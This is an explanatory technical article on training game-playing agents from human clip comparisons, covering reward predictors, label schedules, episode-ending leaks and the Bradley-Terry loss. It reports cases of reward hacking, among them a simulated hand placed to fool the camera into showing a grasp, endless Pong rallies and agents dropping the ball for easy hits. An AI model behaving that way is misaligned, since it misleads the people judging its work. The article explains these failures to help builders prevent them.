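# Training a game-playing agent from human comparisons: the reward predictor, the agent and the feedback schedule

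## How the training loop works

Reinforcement learning from human comparisons trains a program to do something that a person can recognise but would struggle to put into a formula. The person watches pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns from those choices to score any moment of play, and the program practises until its play scores highly. OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method's present form in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and a variant later became a standard stage in training chatbots. One person can build and run the whole system on a small game such as Pong or CartPole.

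### Some terms

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error. It acts on an environment, which is a game in most of what follows. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the last few screen images, picks an action, such as a joystick move, and ordinarily receives a reward, which is a single number. In the usual Atari set-up, one agent step covers four video frames, so the agent makes about 15 decisions per second of play. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. For Atari, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

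An episode is one run from start to finish. In Pong, that is a match to 21 points. CartPole is a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole hinged on top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track, and an episode is one attempt. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions during the run.

The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for Atari, a reward 69 steps away (between four and five seconds of play) counts half as much as an immediate one. Because later rewards count, the reward can be very sparse. Pong gives +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when it gets past the agent, but the agent has to discover how to move the paddle sensibly without any reward for doing so.

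### Why learn a reward at all

Most tasks, unlike Pong, don't come with a score, so somebody has to write the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

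Their best-known demonstration is a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the result as successful but much less elegant. This was an informal test of one behaviour, with the researchers as labellers, so the difference in time is weak evidence for the method. A better argument is that the same procedure works when a game's own score rewards something other than the desired behaviour. Enduro is a racing game that rewards overtaking. With roughly 1,300 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to stay level with the other cars instead. It did so for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background scenery disrupted this.

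A person could also show the agent what to do. But demonstrating takes skill at the task, while judging takes only the ability to tell a good outcome from a bad one, and some bodies (a robot with many joints and no human shape) are close to impossible for a person to steer. Imitation also ties the agent to the demonstrator's level. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had recordings from an expert game tester who lost at Pong by eight points on average. Agents that learned from comparisons alone won by about 19. (The comparisons in that experiment came from a synthetic labeller, a program that answers according to the game's hidden score, so the gap shows what comparisons can convey and not how well people supply them.)

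Reinforcement learning needs far too much play for a person to reward the agent directly at every step. Ibarz and colleagues trained each agent for 50 million agent steps, which is more than 900 hours at 15 steps a second. Their largest label schedule had 6,800 comparisons of two 25-step clips each, or 340,000 steps. That is under 1% of the total, and the learned reward covers the rest.

The agent ends up pursuing what looks good to the labeller, even if it hasn't done the task. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick lines in the scene to help the labeller judge depth.

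### Once round the loop

The system has three parts: the agent, the labeller and the reward predictor. The reward predictor, which many papers call a reward model, is the network that gives each moment of play a number.

The agent plays the game using a policy network, which takes the last four observations, each an 84 by 84 pixel grayscale image, and outputs a joystick move. The builder sends the game's own score, called the true score, to a log file and uses it only to evaluate the run afterwards. During training, the agent's reward at each step is the reward predictor's output, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward.

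Meanwhile the program cuts clips out of the recorded play. A clip ("trajectory segment" in the papers) lasts one to two seconds, and in both Atari studies it is 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds. The labeller sees two clips side by side and chooses one of four answers: left is better, right is better, a tie, or can't tell. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows these answers as buttons under the video. The program discards "can't tell" answers and stores each of the others as the two clips and a pair of weights: (1, 0) if the left clip won, (0, 1) if the right one did, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

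Next, the reward predictor learns from the stored comparisons. For each comparison, it assigns a number to every step in both clips and adds up the numbers for each clip. Training adjusts the predictor's weights so that the clip the labeller preferred has the larger total.

The labeller judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for each moment, so the network has to infer from many comparisons which of a clip's 25 steps earned the preference. Images of the ball slipping past the opponent appear mostly in preferred clips, while images of the ball drifting across mid-court appear about equally in preferred and rejected ones, so the network fits the labeller's choices best by giving high rewards to the ball slipping past. It may also give some reward to whatever tends to come just before. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this sometimes helps. On their simulated robots, agents trained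 from 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

Finally the updated predictor goes back to the agent, which keeps playing under the revised reward, and its new play supplies the next clips.

| Link | What passes along it | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Game and agent | Screen images one way, a joystick move the other | Nothing; the emulator runs much faster than real time |
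| Agent to labeller | Pairs of clips | The labeller, until there is enough recorded play to cut clips from |
| Labeller to reward predictor | Two clips and a pair of weights | The predictor's first fit, until the initial comparisons are in |
| Reward predictor to agent | New network weights, and through them a reward for every step | The agent's learning, until the predictor has had its first fit |
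| Game to log file | The true score | Nothing; neither the agent nor the predictor receives it |

The waiting matters most at the start, because an untrained predictor outputs arbitrary rewards, and an agent that practises on them can settle permanently into a bad policy. To make this less likely in the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 initial comparisons of random play and trained the predictor on them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn. After that, the parts can run at the same time or take turns. Either way, the agent gets far more practice than the labeller can watch. Teaching the backflip took about an hour, during which the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

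Leike and colleagues stress that this design separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour, which means the predicted reward works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. The two kinds of learning still affect each other. The agent's current behaviour determines which clips exist, the clips determine where the predictor is accurate, and the predictor affects what the agent learns next. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their Pong comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The predictor had learned about missing the ball, because random play is full of misses, but had little data on winning. Behaviour that raises the predicted reward while the true score stays flat or falls is called reward hacking. Fresh comparisons are the main defence, because a labeller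 who sees the endless rally can judge it worse than other clips.

### Where the method came from

Researchers studied learning from comparisons before 2017. In *APRIL* (2012), Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had an expert watch a complete trajectory and say whether it improved on the best one so far. A couple of dozen answers were enough, but the tasks were only control problems with four degrees of freedom and small discrete worlds. The reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, which are quantities that a programmer picks in advance as relevant, such as the distance between ball and paddle in Pong. In separate work that year, Aaron Wilson and colleagues used short segments, but they assumed that the reward measured closeness to an unknown target policy and used simulated answers instead of human ones.

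Christiano and colleagues kept the basic scheme but changed the parts that prevented it from scaling. They replaced the hand-coded features with a neural network that takes raw pixels as input. They also used short clips instead of whole trajectories, which raised the number of comparisons about a hundredfold while human time grew less than tenfold. They continued to collect comparisons while the agent trained.

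On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 3,300 comparisons answered synthetically, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. With 5,500 answers from people, it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and an agent moving at random almost never passes one. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

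A year later, Ibarz and colleagues addressed two weaknesses in learning from comparisons. An agent that explores at random shows the labeller little worth comparing, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of the labeller's time. The researchers therefore trained the agent to imitate demonstrations first, then used comparisons to improve its play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone but did make progress with demonstrations. Across their nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

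Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the actor-critic method used by Christiano and colleagues, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, with deep Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. With synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, the score on Enduro rose from 0 to about 1,600, BeamRider fell from about 10,000 to 3,000, and Pong stayed at 19 or 20. The numbers of comparisons differed (5,500 against 6,800), but not by enough to explain such large changes. Evidently the agent's algorithm can matter as much as anything the labeller does. This is also a reason to start with Pong, which seems to work with either algorithm.

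The training loop does not require a laboratory. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* presents RL-Teacher, which implements a reward predictor and a labelling web page in under 1,000 lines of Python and comes with ready-made agents. The documentation in the *rl-teacher* repository gives an example with a simulated robot arm. The program records random movement, waits until the labeller has answered 175 comparisons, fits the predictor, and then requests another answer every few seconds.

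Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 system alone, as a side project. He started with a task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, went on to Pong with synthetic comparisons, and then used his own comparisons to teach an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he says the project took about eight months instead of the three he had planned, and that he spent most of the working hours debugging. AE Studio, a software consultancy, later wrote *ae rlhf* so that one person could run the whole process. Its parts run one after another rather than simultaneously, and it includes CartPole and Atari examples.

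### The same idea in language models

Most people now encounter this method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version used for chatbots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (print edition 2026) describes how far it has moved from the game-playing original. The starting state is a prompt from a dataset, the model's complete answer counts as one action, and that answer does not determine the next prompt. The reward model scores the whole answer rather than each moment, usually without discounting. The policy starts as a capable pretrained model, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from that starting point, whereas a Pong agent starts from random weights and there is no reason to keep it close to them. Developers often collect the comparisons in large batches before training. An early recipe used answer pairs for tens of thousands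 of prompts, and a more recent open one, Tülu 3, used about a million pairs. By 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training that combine learning from preferences with other methods. Advice from chatbot training therefore needs care when applied to games. A game-playing agent changes far more during training, so comparisons collected early become outdated.

### What the builder has to decide

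The choices come up in roughly this order:

1. What to hide from the agent, and what to ask the labeller. Christiano and colleagues painted over the on-screen score and stopped signalling lost lives, because both give the task away. The wording of the question matters as much: "pass the other cars" and "stay level with them" produce different agents from the same game.

2. What kind of network the reward predictor should be, and how to keep it from memorising a few hundred comparisons instead of learning from them.

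3. How many initial comparisons to collect. Both Atari studies used 500 in their full schedules and RL-Teacher's example uses 175. When they all come from random play, extra ones may only show more of the same fumbling.

4. Which reinforcement learning algorithm to use, and how to keep the reward on a steady scale while the predictor behind it changes.

5. How long to let the agent train between one batch of comparisons and the next (the feedback interval), and how the total should spread over the run (the label schedule). Both Atari studies asked for fewer comparisons as training went on.

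6. Which clips to show, and how many hours of labelling to pay for. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors, an ensemble, and picked the pairs on which they disagreed most. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain from this and picked at random.

7. What to record, so that a failed run points to the part that failed. At a minimum this means the predicted reward and, where the game has one, the true score, plotted over the same agent steps.

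## Preparing the game and the question put to the labeller

An agent can learn a game's goal from sources other than the labeller's answers. It may then play well even if the comparisons taught it little, and the builder can't tell this from its score. The builder therefore has to find these sources before collecting any comparisons. The builder must also decide how long the clips should be and exactly what to ask about them, because the reward predictor learns whatever the labeller actually judged.

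### What the game gives away

The score on the screen is the most obvious leak. The reward predictor's input is the screen image, so it could learn to reward changing digits and ignore the play. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score area in all seven of their Atari games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The mask has to be the same on every image. Ibarz and colleagues noticed by accident that a small misalignment between the masks on their demonstrations and on the agent's own screen images cut scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

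Lost lives and episode endings are harder to spot. Atari training code usually runs the game through standard wrappers, layers of code between the game and the agent. One of these ends the episode whenever the agent loses a life, and the learning algorithm counts no reward after an ending. If the predicted rewards are mostly positive, an agent that loses a life forfeits the reward it would have collected afterwards, so it learns to stay alive even if no comparison involved dying. If they are mostly negative, the agent learns to die quickly because that avoids further negative rewards.

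Both Atari studies withheld these signals. The game still restarts when it is over, but the agent isn't told and experiences one continuous episode. Losing would then have no consequence for the agent, so the researchers replaced each ending with a penalty in every game except Pong (probably because a Pong match ends at 21 points whoever wins). The penalty is part of the score that the synthetic labeller uses to compare clips. The agent doesn't receive it directly, so the reward predictor has to learn it from the labeller's answers, much as it would from a person who dislikes seeing the agent die.

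The penalty can be too small. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before it runs out of air, but the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to do this. Staying down gave them extra time to shoot enemies, which made up for the penalty at the end of the game.

The simulated robots had a similar leak, since an episode normally ended when the robot fell over. Christiano and colleagues let the episode continue and penalised the robot for leaving the permitted range of positions. Instead of making such changes themselves, builders can use seals, a toolkit that includes versions of common test environments with episode boundaries and other side channels removed.

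### CartPole with its ending left in

In CartPole, the end of a game can reveal a lot about the true score. The standard game stops when the pole falls or after 500 steps. The true score is +1 for every step that the pole stays upright (Chrysovergis, 2021, *Proximal Policy Optimization*).

Suppose the reward predictor has learned nothing and outputs the same number c at every step. An agent that drops the pole after T steps collects

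c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an agent that lasts 20 steps collects a discounted reward of about 18 and one that lasts 500 steps collects about 99, so the agent learns to balance the pole. At c = 1 the useless predictor's output is identical to the true score, but any other positive c has the same effect. If c is −1, the totals are about −18 and −99, so the agent learns to drop the pole as fast as it can.

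The developers of imitation, a Python library for reward and imitation learning, conclude in its documentation that an algorithm can solve CartPole by learning only the sign of the reward. The same is true of MountainCar, but the sign has to be negative because the episode ends when the car reaches its goal, a hilltop. The developers also cite a 2021 experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL, an imitation learning method, reached a third of expert performance without seeing any expert demonstrations, because its rewards happened to be biased towards the sign that suited the task.

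Comparisons don't determine the sign of the predicted reward. If the predictor adds the same amount to every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise equally, and its predictions about which clip the labeller prefers stay the same. The sign can then depend on where the builder's code happens to set the zero point.

The solution is to run every episode for a fixed number of steps, whether or not the pole falls. A constant reward then gives every agent the same total, and the agent can learn to balance only if the predictor assigns more reward to upright steps than to fallen ones. This makes labelling duller, since early clips mostly show a fallen pole. Christiano and colleagues included a simple cart-and-pole task in their robotics experiments and warned their contractors to expect many ties when the pole was down and many "can't tell" answers when it was off the side of the screen.

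By default, imitation will not train from comparisons when episode length can vary. The user can override this, and the developers accept a few reasons for doing so, such as checking that the code runs. CartPole with its early ending left in is fine for that check.

The CartPole example in AE Studio's *ae rlhf* resets the game when the pole tips too far, but AE Studio doesn't document whether the learning algorithm treats the reset as the end of an episode. AE Studio's agent kept the pole up after one round of training and stopped most of the cart's sideways drift after a second. If the reset does end the episode, a constant reward would also produce the first result. The second result is somewhat better evidence that the comparisons worked, although the standard game also ends when the cart leaves the track. A builder can test for this problem by replacing the predictor's output with the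 number 1 and training a new agent. If that agent learns to balance the pole, the episode endings are giving it information about the task.

### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues used 25-step clips (1.7 seconds) for Atari and 1.5-second clips for the simulated robots. The robot clips were 15 to 60 steps long, depending on the task.

They also tried clips of a single step, and the agents did much worse. Matching the normal results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips worked better because each comparison covered more behaviour. The difference can't have come from people finding single frames hard to judge, since a program answered the 700 comparisons in each run. They ran this test only on the robots because the Atari predictor needs four consecutive frames to produce any output.

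Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. For example, suppose a version of Pong has a 2% chance of a point being scored at each step. If the labeller compares two single steps, only 4% of pairs include a point, and nearly all the rest are ties. With two 25-step clips, 64% of pairs include a point. Each comparison is therefore 16 times as likely to include one, but the labeller has to watch 25 times as much play. Doubling the clips to 50 steps raises the figure only to 87%. Longer clips also make it harder for the predictor to identify which moment led to the preference.

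How far to shorten the clips depends on how long people take to judge them. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, so cutting the clip further saved no time. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clip for which this proportional growth held. A builder can find that length by timing a couple of dozen comparisons at each of several lengths (half a second, one second, two, four) and looking for the point below which the time per answer stops falling. The length will differ between games, because someone can judge a falling pole almost instantly, but a confusing game such as Qbert may need longer clips.

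Two recent experiments broadly agree with this. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several people with different priorities, compares clips of 50, 35 and 1 step, with 300 comparisons from each teacher. Longer clips did somewhat better, but even single steps worked. The number of comparisons was fixed, so the result doesn't show whether the longer clips were worth the extra viewing time. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) derives an error bound under which clips can be too short or too long, and a small experiment was consistent with the theory. Its method trains the policy without a reward predictor and multiplies together one probability ratio for every step in the clip. Such products tend to become noisy as clips get longer, so the longest useful clip may be shorter for this method than for the loop described here.

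### The four answers

The labeller can answer with the arrow keys, which is faster than clicking:

| Answer | Key | When to give it | What the program stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is better | Left | Better things happen in the left clip | Both clips and (1, 0) |
| Right is better | Right | Better things happen in the right clip | Both clips and (0, 1) |
| Tie | Up | Both clips look about equally good | Both clips and (0.5, 0.5) |
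| Can't tell | Down | The labeller doesn't understand what is going on | Nothing |

People easily confuse "tie" with "can't tell", but the two answers have different effects. A tie trains the predictor to give the two clips equal totals, so a labeller who answers "tie" out of confusion may teach it that a good clip and a bad one are worth the same. "Can't tell" avoids this but wastes the time spent watching, and Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to use it only when they were really confused.

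Genuine ties are useful as long as they aren't too common. In games with rare rewards, both clips in a pair often contain no reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that such pairs made up a large share of the comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which left the predictor with fewer informative answers.

Some researchers collect more information than these four answers provide. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues review several extensions in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. In one study, labellers moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred a clip. They found this slightly harder than choosing between fixed answers, but the agent learned significantly better. In another, labellers marked the part of the image that mattered, which took little extra effort and reduced the number of answers needed. In *Reason-guided Human Reward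 Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the labeller gives a reason with each preference, and the predictor learns to predict the reason as well as the reward. The four basic answers are enough for a first build on Pong or CartPole, and every extension means changing both the labelling page and the predictor's training.

### What to tell the labeller

Christiano and colleagues published the instructions they gave their contractors, which make a good template. Each contractor had to play an Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, because it's often hard to tell what a game is about from short clips alone. The main instruction was to choose the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what the clip shows. How the agent got into its situation doesn't matter, so a clip isn't better just because the agent has more lives left or has reached a later level.

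The instructions for each game also included a line or two on what counts as good play. In Pong, getting the ball past the opponent's paddle is good and letting it past the agent's own is bad. The labeller was supposed to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead at the start, but as definitely bad if the clip showed the agent dying.

These rules matter because the predictor is trained on the assumption that the labeller prefers the clip whose steps add up to the larger reward. People don't always judge like that. In the task where a dot should move to the centre of a square, for example, one clip might show the dot moving from the edge to halfway in, and the other might show the same journey in reverse. If the reward depends only on distance from the centre, the totals are equal and the predictor predicts that the labeller is equally likely to choose either clip, but most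 people would choose the one where the dot is getting closer. Assmus and colleagues use a similar example to argue that people also judge where a clip is heading, and they add an estimate of future reward to their formula.

People may instead judge the quality of the decisions in each clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One clip can have the larger total even though the other shows the best possible driving from where the car started. A labeller who adds up rewards picks the clip with the larger total, while one who looks for mistakes picks the clip with the best driving.

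Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether labellers can be steered towards the rule the algorithm assumes they use. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but it requires a known reward, which a real project doesn't have. Training people to apply a particular rule also worked well in the game they trained on. In a new game, training in one of the rules had no effect, possibly because the training was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question moved answers towards the intended rule, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings.

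A better question is therefore worth writing because it takes no extra work, but it won't remove the mismatch. "In which clip do better things happen?" is closer to the predictor's assumption than "Which agent is playing better?", which prompts labellers to judge skill. For some tasks, the instructions can also explain how to add up the good and bad moments in a clip. When a robot arm had to reach a red dot, Christiano and colleagues told labellers that being near for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Someone who labels alone should write down such rules too, because their standard may otherwise shift between sessions.

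### When the labeller wants something other than the score

Even with clear instructions, people reward things that the game doesn't. Sometimes this helps, as it did when the Enduro labellers gave credit for catching up with other cars. Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright, and human answers worked much better than synthetic ones. Ibarz and colleagues found that human answers also worked better than synthetic ones in BeamRider, probably for a similar reason.

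In other games it hurt. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to let the ball drop and get an easy hit when play restarted. The written instructions may have contributed. The 2017 guide to Breakout lists hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks, although the one for Pong mentions only getting the ball past a paddle.

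In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous underground maze, the labellers punished dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. Random labelling mistakes also contributed to the poor result in that game. More generally, labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, presumably to encourage exploration. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent instead got stuck repeating the same behaviour without making progress.

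Whether the extra reward helps or harms seems to depend on whether the agent can keep collecting it without doing the task. Catching up with a car in Enduro usually leads to passing it. In Pong, an agent can hit the ball forever without winning a point, and in Montezuma's Revenge it can avoid dying by hardly moving. This explanation is plausible but not established, because each of these human results comes from only one run per game. Before rewarding a sign of progress, the labeller can consider what an agent would do if that sign were its only source of reward.

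The true score can also include things the labeller can't see. The standard robot tasks subtract points for using large forces at the joints, which don't show up in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed this term from the true score, since the predictor couldn't have learned it from any number of comparisons.

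## Fitting the reward predictor to comparisons

Training the reward predictor requires a formula that predicts the labeller's answer from the predicted rewards in two clips, and a measure of that prediction's error.

### From rewards to a predicted answer

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Let S₁ and S₂ be the total predicted rewards of the left and right clips. The model gives each clip a strength of exp(S), which is always positive, and assumes that the labeller chooses each clip with a probability proportional to its strength:

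P(left) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(S₁) gives

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

so the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

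Using a plain sum means assuming that the labeller doesn't care when in the clip something happens. Christiano and colleagues say that discounting would also be reasonable, but it would change little for short clips. With γ = 0.99, the last of 25 steps would still count 79% as much as the first.

### The loss

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The loss used here is the cross-entropy, which for a clear preference is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's answer.

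Suppose the totals are 1.0 for the left clip and 0.2 for the right. The difference is 0.8, so P(left) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller chose left and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the labeller chose right.

If (μ₁, μ₂) are the two weights stored for an answer, the general formula is

loss = −μ₁ ln P(left) − μ₂ ln P(right)

added up over all the comparisons. A tie has weights of (0.5, 0.5), so in this example its loss is halfway between 0.37 and 1.17, or 0.77. The lowest loss a tie can have is ln 2 = 0.69, when the totals are equal.

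Each step's reward counts equally toward its clip's total, so one comparison pushes all 25 rewards in a clip equally and can't pick out the step that won the point. The strength of the push is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. If the labeller chose left in the example, training pushes every reward in the left clip up with a strength of 0.31 and every reward in the right clip down with the same strength. If the model had already given left a probability of 0.98, the strength would be only 0.02.

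Ties also keep the average loss above zero, even for a perfect predictor. If 40% of the answers are ties, the loss is at least 0.28. Ibarz and colleagues compared each game's loss with this minimum. The loss was fairly close to the minimum in Breakout and BeamRider, 50 to 100% above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times as high in Enduro. Yet the Enduro agent played well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the synthetic labeller often preferred one of two nearly identical clips. The predictor didn't learn these tiny differences, but it did learn about events such as crashes, which cost many points. A high loss is therefore a reason to check which comparisons the predictor gets wrong before deciding that it has failed.

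### Allowing for a slip of the key

The Bradley-Terry model expects mistakes, but it expects them to become extremely rare as the difference between clips grows. At a difference of 8, it predicts that the labeller will choose the worse clip about once in 3,000 comparisons. People press the wrong key more often than that, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Ibarz and colleagues give the formula:

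P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

The 0.05 is there because a random answer favours each clip half the time. The program uses P′ instead of P in the loss. In the table, the push is how strongly one comparison moves each step's reward, and a negative difference means the labeller chose the clip with the lower total.

| Difference in favour of the chosen clip | Loss without allowance | Loss with allowance | Push without allowance | Push with allowance |
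|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 2.72 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| −8 | 8.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The allowance hardly changes the loss when the prediction is right or only slightly wrong. At a difference of −8, it reduces the loss from about 8.0 to about 3.0, which is roughly the maximum for any comparison (−ln 0.05). It also reduces the size of the gradient from 1.00 to 0.006, so one mistaken key press on an obvious pair has almost no effect on the predictor.

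The same property could cause trouble when the predictor is wrong and the labeller is right. The agent might find a useless behaviour that the predictor rates very highly. Even if the labeller rejects it in clip after clip, each correction has very little effect when the predicted difference is large. Methods that keep the network's outputs small reduce this risk, which is one reason to use them with the allowance.

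A 10% chance of a random answer means about 5% of answers are wrong, because a random answer is right half the time. Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5 to 10% of their human labellers' answers, so 5% is realistic or slightly low. They also gave the synthetic labeller similar error rates, which had only a minor effect in most games. In the imitation library, the preference model's `noise_prob` setting controls the chance of a random answer.

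### What comparisons can't determine

As the CartPole example showed, adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted answers when the clips are equally long. If one clip had 25 steps and the other 20, the constant would shift the difference between their total rewards by 5c, so the predictor could learn to favor longer or shorter clips. Cutting every clip to the same length is the simplest way to avoid this.

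Comparisons also provide little information about the overall size of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the worked example raises the difference from 0.8 to 1.6, which increases the probability from 0.69 to 0.83 and halves the loss. If the predictor already puts every pair in the right order and there are no ties, scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss. The outputs keep growing until something else in the training limits them, so their size depends mostly on the training settings and on how consistent the labeller is.

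The relative sizes of rewards are uncertain too. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a labeller comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one comparing 10 and 100. To learn that 100 is much more than 11, the predictor needs other comparisons that link them, such as a clip with one large reward against a clip with several small ones. In Seaquest, the agents never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons didn't show how much more valuable it is to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot enemies. Pong is easier in this respect because its only rewards are for winning and losing a point, and they have the same size.

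The zero point and scale of the predictor's output are arbitrary, so the program normalises the output before giving it to the agent. It subtracts the mean and rescales the result to a fixed standard deviation, which both Atari studies set to 0.05. Suppose the raw outputs have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A raw output of 3.8 is two standard deviations above the mean, so the agent receives a reward of 0.1. A game's rewards would also have a standard deviation of 0.05 if one step in every 400 gave +1 or −1, equally often, and the other steps gave 0.

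Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for their simulated robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. The value of 0.05 let them reuse the learning rate and exploration settings that worked with the games' real rewards, though they say they could have adjusted those settings instead. Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment and found it important for stable training. They recalculated the mean and standard deviation every 100,000 agent steps, using the clips in the stored comparisons.

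It's safest to normalise only the reward sent to the agent and to fit the predictor using its raw outputs, as Rahtz did. If the outputs were normalised to a standard deviation of 0.05 during fitting and varied independently between steps, the totals of two 25-step clips would typically differ by only 0.35. That corresponds to a preference probability of 0.59, so the predictor could rarely make a confident prediction.

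imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial, skips normalisation in its short demonstration but recommends it for real training. It also warns users to stop updating the running mean and standard deviation during evaluation. Such details deserve care, since a normalisation bug can ruin a run even when the predictor ranks clips well.

### The network

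For Atari, the predictor takes the same four stacked images as the policy, because a single image shows where the Pong ball is but not which way it is moving. The predictor doesn't receive the agent's action. Ibarz and colleagues tried adding it and saw no improvement.

The images pass through four convolutional layers, each of which slides 16 small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The filters are 7 by 7, 5 by 5, 3 by 3 and 3 by 3 pixels, and they move 3, 2, 1 and 1 pixels at a time. If the layers add no padding at the edges, the 84 by 84 grid shrinks to 26 by 26, then 11, 9 and finally 7, so the last convolutional layer outputs 7 × 7 × 16 = 784 numbers. These go into a fully connected layer of 64 units and then to a single output, the reward. After each hidden layer, a leaky ReLU keeps positive values unchanged and multiplies negative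 ones by 0.01.

This network is small by current standards, but it has about 65,000 adjustable weights, and the builder may have only 500 comparisons to fit them. For the robots, where the input was a short list of numbers instead of images, Christiano and colleagues used two layers of 64 units each. A similar network also suits CartPole, where the input is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation.

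The reward predictor could be even simpler if the designer can list what matters in the game. In a 2023–24 student project, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures*, El Amrani trained simulated robots to build a bridge out of blocks. The project compared a convolutional network with a weighted sum of six hand-coded features, such as whether the bridge had collapsed and whether the latest block had narrowed the gap. After 20 rounds of synthetic comparisons, an agent trained on the weighted sum completed every bridge in the final test, while one trained on the network's rewards completed none.

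The test favoured the weighted sum, because the synthetic labeller's own reward was a weighted sum of the same six features. El Amrani also suspects that the network needed much longer training, and ran most experiments only once. Still, six weights are easy to inspect. The learned reward gave too much credit for narrowing the gap, which is probably why the agent sometimes added a useless block on top of the bridge. Finding such an error in 65,000 weights would be much harder. However, a weighted sum can't reward anything the builder forgot to list.

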